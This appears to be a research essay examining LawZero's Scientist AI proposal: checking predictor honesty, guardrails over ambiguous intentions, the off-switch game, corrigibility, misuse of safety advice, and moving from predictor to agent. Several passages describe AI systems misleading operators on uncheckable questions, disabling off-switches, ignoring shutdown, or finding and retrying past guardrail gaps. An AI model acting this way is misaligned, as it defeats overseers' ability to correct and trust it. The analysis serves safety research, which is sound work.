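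Sealed predictions reveal poor calibration and ignorance, but they can miss dishonesty. If the predictor can tell which answers people will check, it can be honest about those and misleading about the rest. A laboratory can make this harder by asking about many recipes and then testing a random selection. If the predictor gives misleading answers about 10 recipes out of 100, testing 10 at random has a 67 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and testing 20 has a 90 per cent chance. This works only for recipes that the laboratory could safely test. If it would never train a certain kind of agent as an experiment, a capable predictor could probably work that out and give misleading answers about that kind of agent.

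### Reading explanations and checking proofs

Reviewers can check the Explainer's intermediate statements before any result is available. They can notice that a step has no evidence, or that the argument ignores an obvious alternative, such as the agent behaving well only because it recognised the test. They are less likely to notice a slight exaggeration at every step, and they can't see a consideration that the explanation leaves out unless they think of it themselves.

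Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and that someone plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers find 45 of 50 planted false steps, they catch about 90 per cent of errors of that kind. But real errors may be subtler than any the testers think to plant.

Human reviewers may also share the predictor's mistakes, since it learned from what people wrote. Spiro compared the biases of his three models with those of human forecasters on questions settled before ChatGPT's launch. The two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas, which suggests that the models inherited some human errors. This is weak evidence, because there were only five areas and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is still a reason not to treat a reviewer's agreement as fully independent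 confirmation.

A program that checks proofs doesn't have this problem. Ghanem argues that formal checks restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, but that people must still decide what the system should do.

### The rule of three

However a laboratory checks the answers, it needs to know how much a clean record is worth. If the predictor fails on a share p of questions, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This drops to 5 per cent when np equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. With no failures in n tests, the laboratory can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about

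3 / n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.1 per cent. One failure in those tests would raise it to about 0.16 per cent.

Only dangerous cases help bound how often the predictor misses danger. If 30 of the 3,000 recipes were dangerous and the predictor caught them all, its miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. The same is true if the 3,000 questions are 100 rewordings of each of 30 situations, because the predictor will mostly get all the rewordings of a situation right or all of them wrong.

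The rule also limits what anyone can claim for an ensemble. To confirm by testing that three predictors all miss the same danger at most once in a million cases, a laboratory would need about three million dangerous cases with no joint miss. With 300 cases it could claim only that the joint miss rate is below 1 per cent, which is no better than the rate assumed for each predictor alone. Any claim of one in a million would therefore rest on an argument that the predictors' errors are independent, and measurements of language models suggest that their errors are correlated.

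### The question that nobody can test

The rule of three applies only to questions like those tested. A laboratory can test whether a ban reduces cheating in a small model, or whether a recipe will make a familiar kind of agent flatter its users. But the laboratory most needs to know whether an agent more capable than any before will deceive its operators once it can get away with it. The 3,000 questions can't include that one, because finding the answer would mean building the agent and giving it the chance to deceive them.

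Researchers can narrow the gap by making the tests more like the real question. They could train small agents with hidden goals, give the predictor only the evidence that a laboratory would normally have, and ask it whether each agent is deceptive. The testers would know the answers, but given the predictor's evidence, the questions would look as hard to check as the real one. Canavan and colleagues similarly recommend testing methods of eliciting truth on data with the same difficulties as the methods' most important uses. They warn that where no true answers are available, a method can fail unnoticed until the failure is catastrophic.

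Even if the predictor did well on such tests, real use would differ in two ways. The real agent would be more capable than the test agents, so it might hide its goals in ways that nobody had thought to build into them. The stakes would also be higher, so a predictor with a goal of its own might have a reason to mislead the laboratory that it lacked in the tests. The case for trusting the predictor about the real agent therefore has to come from how the predictor was trained. LawZero's proposed search for dangerous Predictors could refute that case but not establish it.

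## Setting an agent's objective from a probability distribution over human intentions

A predictor could help set an agent's objective, as well as judge agents that other people have designed. Suppose a customer tells the laboratory's coding agent to "clear out the old files". The customer has one meaning in mind, but "old" could mean any file that nobody has opened for a year, or only drafts that a later version has replaced. An agent with one fixed goal would act on a single reading, which might be the wrong one. Instead, the predictor could give each reading a probability, and the agent could take all the readings into account when it chooses what to do.

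Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose setting an agent's objective from a probability distribution over human intentions to protect against goal misspecification. They argue that a slight ambiguity in a safety rule becomes dangerous when a powerful system searches for plans, much as people with enough at stake find ways to obey the letter of a law but not its spirit. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because a network scores just as well if it assigns all its probability to one of several equally good explanations, whereas the Bayesian posterior gives weight to all of them.

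### The interpretation check

The 2025 paper applies the idea to guardrails. In an "interpretation check", the theory generator proposes plausible readings of a safety rule, with a probability for each. The inference machine then estimates the probability that the agent's proposed action would violate at least one plausible reading. If that probability is above a limit, the guardrail rejects the action. The system might then fall back on a simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds, or refer the case to a person.

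The phrase "at least one plausible reading" is ambiguous. Suppose the agent has a rule against destroying the customer's records, and deleting the old files would break it on only one reading, which has a probability of 2 per cent. The probability of a violation could be 2 per cent, the chance that the customer meant that reading. Or, if 2 per cent is enough to count as plausible, the action is certain to violate a plausible reading. The paper's description of the check suggests the second method, but elsewhere it refers to the expected probability of harm, which suggests the first.

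The first method, adding up the probabilities, is more robust. If the generator described the 2 per cent reading in three slightly different ways, each version might get about 0.7 per cent. A guardrail that ignored readings below 1 per cent would then ignore all three and approve the deletion, but the sum would still be 2 per cent.

### Averaging or vetoing

To choose between plans, an agent also needs to know how good each plan is under each interpretation of the request. The table gives invented scores for two ways of clearing out the files.

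| Plan | Score on the readings with 98% | Score on the reading with 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: delete the files | 10 | −100 | 7.8 |
| Y: move them to an archive | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

An agent that maximises the average score picks X, while one that first vetoes any plan with at least a 1 per cent chance of violating the customer's intention picks Y. The first agent would switch to Y only if the probability of the bad reading rose above about 3.6 per cent, so the two agents choose differently whenever that probability is between 1 and about 3.6 per cent.

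If the agent did this job for 1,000 similar customers, averaging would score 7,800 in total and the veto 6,000, but averaging would destroy files that about 20 customers needed. A company could reasonably accept that loss if it could compensate those customers. The argument for averaging is much weaker when a single bad outcome would be irreversible and affect everyone, because there would be no later successes to make up for it.

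The veto has its own problems. It treats every violation alike, so it would reject X even if the bad reading scored −1 instead of −100, provided that −1 counted as a violation. It can also reject every option. Suppose the customer's rule is "protect our clients' data", and the predictor gives a probability of 0.5 each to a reading that forbids deleting data and one that forbids keeping it for more than a year. Deleting the files breaks the first reading, and archiving them or doing nothing breaks the second. No veto can resolve this, so the agent would have to ask the customer.

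### The scale of the scores

Averaging also depends on how the scores for different readings compare. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that multiplying all the scores for one goal by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best for that goal. The paper calls this harmless, which is true when an agent has only one goal, but it can change the decision when an agent averages over several. In the next table, only the scores on the 2 per cent reading change.

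| Scores for X and Y on the 2% reading | Average for X | Average for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 and 3 | 8.8 | 5.94 | X |
| −100 and 6 | 7.8 | 6.00 | X |
| −200 and 12 | 5.8 | 6.12 | Y |

For each reading, all three rows describe the same preferences. A customer who meant the 2 per cent reading would make the same choices in every row, so we can't tell which row is right from records of such customers' choices.

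Scoring the worst plan 0 and the best plan 1 under each reading would give X an average of 0.98 and Y an average of 0.02, because this scale ignores that losing the files is far worse than having to archive them. Scoring plans by the customer's financial loss under every reading would work better, but only if financial loss measures what matters. The veto needs no common scale, though someone still has to decide which results count as violations.

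### Asking instead of guessing

The agent can often do better than either rule by asking the customer. If the customer answers correctly, the agent can choose X under the readings that together have 98 per cent probability and Y under the other, for an average of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 6 = 9.92. That is 2.12 more than choosing X without asking, so the agent should ask unless the interruption reduces the value by more than 2.12.

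*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this kind of cooperation. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function (a score for each situation and action) from their behaviour. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. If the robot learns that she wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for her, not for itself. The paper proves that the robot can play optimally using only the current situation and its probabilities for the possible reward functions. A predictor would supply those probabilities.

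The game also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a person can make two items, paperclips or staples, and a robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose, for illustration, that a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If she does that here, the robot learns only that she prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. A predictor that treated her behaviour as a simple record of her preferences would miss that she was teaching.

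Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, developed the general argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argues that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour.

### The off-switch game

Part of Russell's argument is that a machine certain of its goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues show how uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

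If plan X is the proposed action, acting at once is worth 7.8 on average and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows what she wants and makes no mistakes would allow X under the readings of her intentions that together have 98 per cent probability, and stop it under the remaining one. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth 9.8, which is 2.0 more than acting at once. The paper proves that, with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

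People make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

9.8(1 − e) − 2e = 9.8 − 11.8e,

which is better than acting at once only if e is below about 17 per cent. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies isn't a good solution. In the paper's simulations, such a robot deferred more but was less useful, and the robot did best when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior. This supports using an honest predictor, which is meant to approximate that posterior.

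The game also shows that a distribution over intentions makes no difference if the agent can't learn anything more about the reward function before it acts. Averaging over possible reward functions then leads to exactly the same behaviour as pursuing their average as a single goal. An agent that averages and never asks therefore has a fixed goal, which gives plan X a score of 7.8 and plan Y a score of 6.

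### What behaviour cannot reveal

Learning from behaviour has limits even when people choose perfectly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases in which the best actions for one goal are also among the best for another. Suppose the customer either needs the old files, so that leaving them alone is the only good choice, or doesn't care about them, so that leaving and deleting them are equally good. Each possibility has a probability of 0.5, and the customer leaves the files alone. A customer who didn't care would do this half the time, so the probability that the customer needs the files rises to only

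0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

More observations would help in this case. They would not help if the two goals had exactly the same best actions.

The problem is worse when people are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function and a planner, the biased process that turns preferences into behaviour. A customer who has kept every file for ten years may value the files and be acting sensibly, or may want them gone and keep putting off deleting them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if one chooses the right planner, so even a perfect forecast of everything a person would do can't determine what the person wants.

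Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations, like the one in LawZero's prior, doesn't rule out the strange combinations. A person with no preferences, whose planner simply produces the observed behaviour, is easier to describe than a person with realistic preferences and biases. Reversing both the preferences and the planner gives a theory about as long as the correct one, in which the person wants the opposite of what they actually want and is very bad at getting it. These results depend on the language used to measure length, and they accept that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about people's preferences or rationality, which observation alone can't supply.

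Bengio's approach partly answers this objection, because the predictor would learn from what people write as well as what they do, including remarks such as "I keep meaning to delete those". Taking this remark at face value is already a normative assumption, but people share it, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. If the predictor learns the ordinary meaning of "the customer wants the files kept", it learns these assumptions along with the word "wants". This is probably enough for most everyday instructions, but it helps much less where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, such as whether a heavy gambler really wants to gamble.

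### An agent that has stopped deferring

Researchers at MIRI have raised another objection, known as "fully updated deference". An uncertain agent defers to a person because the person knows something it doesn't. But the agent can also learn what the person knows through observation, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

In the off-switch game, if the predictor lowers the probability of the bad reading from 2 to 0.1 per cent, waiting is better than acting only when the person decides wrongly less than about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent before. A good predictor may therefore make an agent less willing to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their model, where the person's decision is the only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what the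 person wants, and then decide for itself. A predictor that could work out the customer's intentions from old emails would be such a source.

An agent that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need correction, but an agent may have considered only wrong answers. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only of the colour. It would accept information about the colour, but nobody could persuade it not to make paperclips.

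Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, calculates the cost of a similar error. In his game, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of having a reward function with the wrong sign in one place, and it doesn't know that this is possible. The error matters for only one of two equally likely human preferences, so in 5 per cent of games the agent does something worth −50 to the person, whatever she tells it. The other games are worth at most 2 each, so the average is at most

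0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent calculates that the person will be better off if it ignores her. If the designers hard-code the agent to obey the shutdown instruction, the average rises to 0.9, because sound agents earn 1 and the person shuts down the faulty ones, which earn 0.

The benefit disappears if the agent can take a route that avoids the button. Carey also considers compensating the agent with a reward for being shut down. If the reward is large, even a sound agent shuts itself down. If it equals what the agent would otherwise expect to earn once it reaches the button, the method works when avoiding the button slightly reduces the agent's expected reward, but fails when avoiding it brings even a trivial gain. He argues that safety should depend on something like one small, verified module, because designers are unlikely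 to get every probability and reward right.

LawZero's scaffold would be a natural place for such a module. A rule to stop when the customer says stop can be written in readable code without probabilities. But if the scaffold also ranked plans by their scores, it might choose one that kept the customer from giving the instruction in time. The designers would therefore have to count interference with the stop instruction as a separate harm.

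### Intentions that change or conflict

The cooperative game assumes that there is only one person and that their preferences never change. Both assumptions can cause trouble. Suppose a customer has sent ten messages asking the agent to delete old files and now sends one asking it to keep them. Each message reflects the customer's real intention 90 per cent of the time. If the agent starts at even odds and assumes that the intention is fixed, it will now put the odds in favour of deletion at 9⁹ to one, or about 387 million to one. The customer would have to send nine more messages asking it to keep the files to bring the odds back to even.

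If the agent assumes a 1 per cent chance that the customer changes their mind between messages, the first request to keep the files raises the probability that the customer wants them kept to about 9 per cent, and a second raises it to about 50 per cent. A better predictor would estimate the chance of a change of mind from data. It might also forecast that the customer will regret the deletion in six months, but that wouldn't settle whether the agent should follow the customer's present wish or the future one.

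Averaging can treat conflict between people like uncertainty about one person. Suppose 98 of a company's 100 employees want the files deleted and two need them, with the same scores as before. Choosing X over Y raises the score of each of the 98 by 4, or 392 in total, and lowers the score of each of the other two by 106, or 212 in total, so averaging again picks X. But asking everyone would only confirm the disagreement, whereas asking a single customer would resolve the agent's uncertainty about what that customer wants. How each person's scores are scaled also becomes a question of fairness. If the two employees' scores were doubled, their total loss would be 424 and averaging would pick Y. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending their game to groups with competing objectives but don't do so.

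### Where a better predictor helps

A better predictor can distinguish cases that a weaker one treats alike. Suppose 20 of 1,000 customers need their old files, and a weak predictor gives each customer a 2 per cent chance of needing them. Fifty of the customers work in industries where the law requires them to keep records, and 18 of the 20 are in this group. A better predictor uses this information to give those 50 a 36 per cent chance and the other 950 about 0.2 per cent.

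Averaging and the 1 per cent veto now both archive the files of the 50 customers and delete those of the 950, for an average score of 9.58. With the weaker predictor, averaging scored 7.8 and the veto scored 6. Both predictors are calibrated, so the whole gain comes from separating the customers into these two groups. Better forecasts of each plan's effects should help in a similar way.

This improvement doesn't help if the right reading is missing from the list. A plan that violates only a missing reading passes both rules, and an agent that searches through many plans is more likely to find such a plan. The pessimistic estimates that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 have the same limit. The predictor could reserve some probability, say 2 per cent, for unlisted readings, but a 1 per cent veto that assumed the worst about them would reject every plan. The guardrail would therefore need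 to estimate how each plan is likely to do on an unknown reading. Whether people can undo the plan is a reasonable guide. If the customer meant something that nobody thought of, the laboratory can restore archived files but not deleted ones.

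## Whether advice on agent design also speeds up dangerous agents

An agent that can tell which customers need their old files is safer than one that guesses, and it is also a better product. Much advice on agent design makes agents both safer and more useful in this way. If a laboratory learns why its coding agent cheats and trains one that doesn't, the new agent will also write more programs that work. A predictor could therefore make agents safer and still speed up the development of the dangerous agents that LawZero wants to prevent.

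### How the help could spread

Anyone who can ask the predictor whether a recipe will produce a safe agent can also ask whether it will produce a capable one. For example, they could rank a thousand recipes by the predicted probability that the resulting agent will finish a month-long software project unaided. An honest predictor gives the same answers regardless of who benefits. LawZero acknowledges this, saying that its method produces neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but doesn't produce a saint either.

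Answers to questions about safety can also reveal how to build a more dangerous agent. Suppose the predictor estimates the chance that an agent could break into a hospital's network if told to, and gives 0.5 per cent for one recipe and 8 per cent for another. The estimates that would lead a careful laboratory to choose the first recipe would also help a criminal choose the second.

A program could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly querying it for what a competent agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and adding the result to the next query. The program would supply the memory that the predictor lacks between queries. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could build such a loop deliberately or by accident.

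The predictor can make an existing agent more capable without choosing any of its steps. As an invented example, suppose a task takes 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, so it completes the whole task about 8 per cent of the time. If a predictor catches four out of five wrong steps before the agent takes them, never rejects a right one, and lets the agent try again, the success rate rises to about 59 per cent. A guardrail checks for harmful steps in the same way, so a laboratory that has built one can check for wrong steps by changing only the question it puts to the predictor.

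Finally, laboratories publish safety findings, and others reuse them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues aimed to find a better way to train a strong model on a weak one's labels. Such a method would also be useful to a laboratory that wanted a stronger model and had no interest in safety.

### How many experiments predictions can save

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, explains that accurate prediction speeds up research because researchers can skip experiments whose results they can predict and use their computing budget on those whose results are uncertain.

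Even a weak predictor can help an agent. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two machine-learning programs would score higher. The better model was right 61.5 per cent of the time, but it was much worse at finding the best program in a longer list. The researchers then built an agent that used such predictions to discard weak programs before running them. They report that it converged six times as fast as agents that relied on running their programs, and outperformed them by 6 per cent.

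Wang and colleagues estimated how much good predictions help when a laboratory can test only three of 16 proposed changes. They measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of the 16. Across five pretraining settings, choosing the three with Claude Opus 5 instead of at random cut this shortfall by 77 per cent. When Opus 5 also had the results of experiments in other settings, the cut was 89 per cent.

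Another of their settings is closer to agent design, because it used reinforcement learning to train a model to write code. Choosing a change at random fell 4.2 percentage points short of the best change on a coding benchmark. Opus 5's choices fell 2.2 points short without earlier results and 0.8 points short with them. Forecasting a reinforcement-learning run from its first fifth seems harder. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on past runs, and it did well on pretraining and fine-tuning, but on reinforcement learning it did worse than a forecast that nothing would change.

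All nine of Wang and colleagues' settings measured capability or speed rather than safety. Wang and colleagues call their methods "dual use" and say that better prediction could speed up safety research, but could equally speed up capabilities work or favour organisations with large archives of past experiments.

Predictions still miss some good ideas. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for a change that would make a dog-breed classifier worse, and it proposed a much stronger penalty on large weights. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop in the score, but the score rose by one standard deviation. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions cannot yet replace the experiments.

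### A guardrail against many small harms

LawZero's main defence against misuse is the guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. This suits LawZero's toxin example, where one answer could help someone do something clearly harmful. Advice on agent design is different because each answer may contribute only slightly to a dangerous agent.

Suppose a laboratory asks 1,000 questions about training. Each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.005, and the guardrail triggers at an increase of 0.5. All 1,000 answers pass, but together they raise the risk of harm from 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent.

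Bengio and colleagues (2026) leave developers to show that the total stays within a limit, for example by giving each answer a fixed share of the limit or by keeping a running budget. With a limit of 0.5, equal shares would be 0.0005 per answer, and the guardrail would withhold all 1,000 answers. A running budget would allow the first 100 and refuse the rest. Both methods also need very precise estimates, because one answer raises the risk only from 0.1 per cent to 0.1005 per cent. A neural network's errors could easily be larger than that difference.

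A budget could also stop advice that does more good than harm, because the rule for single answers counts an answer that lowers the risk as a rise of zero. Suppose 600 answers each lower the log-odds by 0.01 and 400 each raise them by 0.005. Together they lower the log-odds by 4, but a budget of 0.5 that counted only the rises would run out after 100 of the 400.

The paper's rule can also fail when a user can reword a question, because it compares releasing an answer with withholding it while the treatment of all other questions stays the same. Suppose a user can ask about the toxin in five ways, and any one answer would raise the risk from 1 to 30 per cent. If the system would answer the other four, withholding the fifth changes nothing, so the fifth answer passes. The same is true of each question, so the system could answer all five. If the system would withhold the other four, releasing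 the fifth would cause the whole rise, so the guardrail would block it. Both patterns are consistent with the rule, so the designers need a further rule that treats the five questions as one.

The designers also have to include a date in their definition of harm. Suppose somebody will almost certainly build a dangerous agent by 2045, and an answer would bring this forward from 2035 to 2030. The answer hardly changes the probability that a dangerous agent will exist by 2045, so a guardrail that used that date would release it. A guardrail that used 2030 would be much more likely to block it.

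### Limiting who can ask and what they can ask

A laboratory could let only approved researchers use the predictor. The scaffold could then record each person's questions, and the 2026 paper allows the guardrail to consider past questions. This would make it harder for someone to get a dangerous question answered by splitting it into harmless-looking parts, unless they shared the parts among several approved users.

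Restricted access works only while the developer keeps the predictor's weights secret. The guardrail is part of the scaffold, so anyone who obtained the weights could query the predictor without the guardrail. Restriction also favours the approved users. If they work for the companies that build the most capable agents, those companies gain an advantage in building them. Bengio and colleagues count the concentration of economic, computing or political resources in a single actor as a harmful event.

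Another defence is to answer only questions about a named safety property, such as "Will this agent tell its operators when a test fails?" This would block direct questions about capability. It would probably work well for properties that few people want to reverse, as hardly anyone wants an agent that hides failures from them, but badly for questions about dangerous abilities, as in the hospital example. Some safety answers would also be hard to interpret without information about capability, since an agent might seem safe only because it is too weak to do harm.

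The developer could also release only a verdict, "acceptable" or "not acceptable", and withhold any recipe the system proposed. This prevents the system from handing out designs, but it does little to stop users who write their own recipes and only need to know which ones work. The developer would also have to fix the risk limit. If users could choose it, they could ask whether the risk is above 50 per cent, then above 25 or 75 per cent, and so on, and seven verdicts would give them the probability to within a percentage point. Honest researchers would also lose access to the predictor's reasons, which they need to improve a design.

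These defences all block some useful advice along with the harmful advice. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that dealing with misuse requires laws, regulation and international treaties as well as technical measures.

### When the advice does more good than harm

Suppose alignment researchers need S more years to learn how to build a safe agent, and somebody will build a dangerous one in D years. If the predictor makes alignment research a times as fast and work on capable agents b times as fast, these become S/a and D/b years. Alignment research finishes first if

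a / b > S / D.

The table uses an S of 10 years and a D of 5, so a must be more than twice b. (All the figures are invented.)

| Effect of the predictor | Safe design known after | Dangerous agent built after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 5 years |
| Both kinds of work 1.25 times as fast | 8 years | 4 years |
| Alignment 1.18 times as fast, capability 1.67 times | 8.5 years | 3 years |
| Alignment 2.5 times as fast, capability 1.25 times | 4 years | 4 years |

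Equal help narrows the gap from five years to four, but the dangerous agent still comes first. It also arrives a year earlier than it would have without the predictor, which leaves governments less time to agree on rules. If alignment research were already ahead, with an S of 4 and a D of 5, the predictor could help capability work slightly more than alignment without changing which finished first.

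The third row shows how a predictor could help capability research more than alignment research even if it were equally accurate in both. Suppose experiments take up 80 per cent of the time in capability research and 30 per cent in alignment research, where people spend more time on arguments and concepts. If the predictor halves the time spent on experiments, capability research takes 60 per cent as long as before and alignment research takes 85 per cent as long. Capability researchers also have more past results and clearer scores for a predictor to learn from.

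LawZero's supporters can reply that capability researchers don't need Scientist AI for this. Ordinary language models already help them choose experiments, and *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model, trained on past runs, that predicts the results of machine-learning programs better than two much larger general models. An honest predictor might therefore add little to capability research but a lot to alignment research, where an ordinary model's answer may be misleading. This is the best argument that the advice would help overall. It assumes that Scientist AI would improve on existing models mainly on safety questions. But LawZero expects its training to make the predictor more accurate in general, which would improve its answers about capability too.

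The effect also depends on how closely gains in safety go with gains in capability. Suppose a laboratory has 16 possible training changes, whose effects on safety and capability follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.6. If it chooses the change that is best for safety, safety will be about 1.77 standard deviations above the average, and capability will also be 0.6 × 1.77, or about 1.06, above average. If it instead chooses the change with the highest value of

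safety − 0.6 × capability,

the safety gain is about 1.41 and the average capability gain is zero. The laboratory keeps 80 per cent of the safety benefit without making the agent more capable than an average change would. But to do this, it has to ask the predictor about capability, which a rule allowing only safety questions would forbid.

None of these studies of predicted experiments measured the ratio of a to b. Measuring it would require comparing similar research groups with and without the predictor, and no trained Scientist AI is publicly known to exist. Researchers also have no common unit for progress in safety and capability, and some effects would appear years later in other laboratories that used the published findings.

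Researchers could measure a small part of the ratio now, using an ordinary language model as the predictor. They could give one group of automated researchers a fixed number of experiments on safety problems, such as the ten faults that Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied, and give another group the same number on capability problems. Half of the automated researchers in each group would see predictions before choosing what to run. Comparing the improvement in each group would show which kind of research the predictions helped more. The experiment would not measure S or D, so people could still disagree about whether the help was enough.

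## When to move from a predictor to an agent

A laboratory that wants to use the predictor has to decide how much to let it do. Researchers could read its answers and act on them themselves, or they could let the answers determine what a machine does next. LawZero's plans imply four stages, with less human control at each successive stage.

| Stage | What the laboratory must know | What would show it | Can it go back? |
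|---|---|---|---|
| **Adviser**: people ask questions and test the answers | The answers improve on what researchers would have guessed | Sealed predictions and repeated experiments | Yes, though others may keep using advice they have copied |
| **Guardrail**: the predictor blocks actions by existing agents | How often it misses harmful actions that an agent is trying to get past it | Planted attacks, including some by agents more capable than the predictor | Mostly, unless people have come to depend on what the guardrail made possible |
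| **Scaffolded agent**: readable code asks the predictor which action to take | The estimates hold for the actions a search selects, and the search can't find gaps in the definition of harm | Long trials in closed environments, an audit of the code, and a safety case | Partly: people can stop the code but can't reverse everything it has done |
| **Separately trained agent**: a new network designed with the predictor's advice | Which goal the agent learned | Forecasts recorded before training and confirmed on weaker agents, plus evidence from other sources | Perhaps not, if the agent can copy itself or resist shutdown |

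A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

When a predictor moves from adviser to guardrail, it still only returns probabilities, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail is already "a kind of agentic thing" because it decides whether an action goes ahead. An agent can also try again after a refusal. In the procedure studied in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), an agent whose action fails the check sees the feedback and proposes another, until it runs out of attempts. If a guardrail misses 1 per cent of harmful actions and each attempt is independent, an agent trying to cause harm would have about a 10 per cent chance of getting a harmful action past it in ten attempts and about a 40 per cent chance in fifty. The laboratory should therefore test the guardrail with retries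 allowed and set a low limit on them.

Switching the guardrail off restores the earlier situation only if nothing else has changed. If the laboratory gave its agents access to customers' systems because the guardrail was in place, it would also have to withdraw that access.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the question of why a laboratory would use an untrusted agent at all if the guardrail overseeing it has to be as intelligent as the agent, as LawZero's 2025 plan requires. The laboratory would already have an equally capable system that probably costs about as much to run. In the interview, Bengio said a guardrail needs less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm, but he also said an agent could find loopholes in a less intelligent guardrail. If the guardrail does have to match the agent's intelligence, that is a good reason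 to build the agent out of the predictor.

### How a predictor could act

According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI until recently was that people want agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio replied that the same honest predictor can become a capable agent and keep the same kind of safety guarantee.

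The simplest version needs no new training. The scaffold lists possible actions and queries the predictor for the probability that each would achieve the user's goal and the probability that it would cause harm. It discards the actions that are too risky, carries out the most promising of the rest, and includes the result in its next round of queries. Wiblin pointed out that critics used to object to oracles because they are so easy to turn into agents this way.

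In an invented example, a customer wants a program by Friday, and the laboratory allows at most a 1 per cent risk of harm.

| Action | Chance of meeting the deadline | Estimated risk of harm | Upper end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and fix the fault | 70% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Restart a server that other teams use | 85% | 0.4% | 6% |
| Switch off the failing tests | 95% | 3% | 5% |

The scaffold would restart the server if it used only the estimates. Bengio wants the system to estimate how reliable its answers are and to reject a question when the answer is unreliable. A scaffold that used the upper end of each range would instead fix the fault, with a lower chance of meeting the deadline.

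The main danger is that a planner will find the actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. Bengio calls a fully adversarial contest between an agent and a guardrail "hopeless", because no neural network is free of mistakes. He proposes that one developer train both as a single network. The network would answer questions about which action to take and about harm, and training would teach it to avoid actions when its estimates of harm are uncertain.

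If the planner and the guardrail use the same network, the planner has no information that the guardrail lacks. But they also share the network's mistakes, and where the network is confidently wrong, the uncertainty range around its estimate will be narrow.

Bengio would avoid reinforcement learning here too. The network would learn from records of what various agents did and what happened next, and would need further training to learn from its own experience.

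The interview covers two designs. In one, code ranks the actions, so people can read the rule that makes the choice. In the other, developers train the network to propose actions directly, so its weights determine the choice and readable code can only check it. The second design would probably be faster and more capable, but it would be much closer to a separately trained agent.

Bengio describes the guarantee as an exponentially small probability that the predictor or the agent will achieve a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a network with random weights could reach only by extraordinary luck. Training starts from such a network and penalises the large departures from the Bayesian posterior that serious harm would require. Developers who fine-tuned an existing model instead of training from scratch would lose the guarantee, although Bengio thinks the result would probably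 still be safe enough to use as a guardrail.

### Where the published proof stops

The theory paper that Bengio promised in the interview covers only the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave safety cases for agentic scaffolds to future work. The abstract of Bengio's 2026 talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, proposes monitors for untrusted agents but doesn't mention an agentic version. No public paper seems to contain the proof for the agent yet.

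The algebra of the theorem should carry over easily. Developers could call a Predictor dangerous if the agent built from it raises the risk of harm above the limit, and the bound of C_bad × R_shell would follow as before. The reason for expecting R_shell to be small does not carry over so easily. In the mental-health example, harm required 10,000 wrong approvals, and nothing was looking for the messages most likely to get them. A planner does look. Suppose it considers N harmful plans, each with k steps, and the guardrail wrongly approves any given step with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The chance that at least one harmful plan passes every check is

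1 − (1 − 0.01ᵏ)ᴺ.

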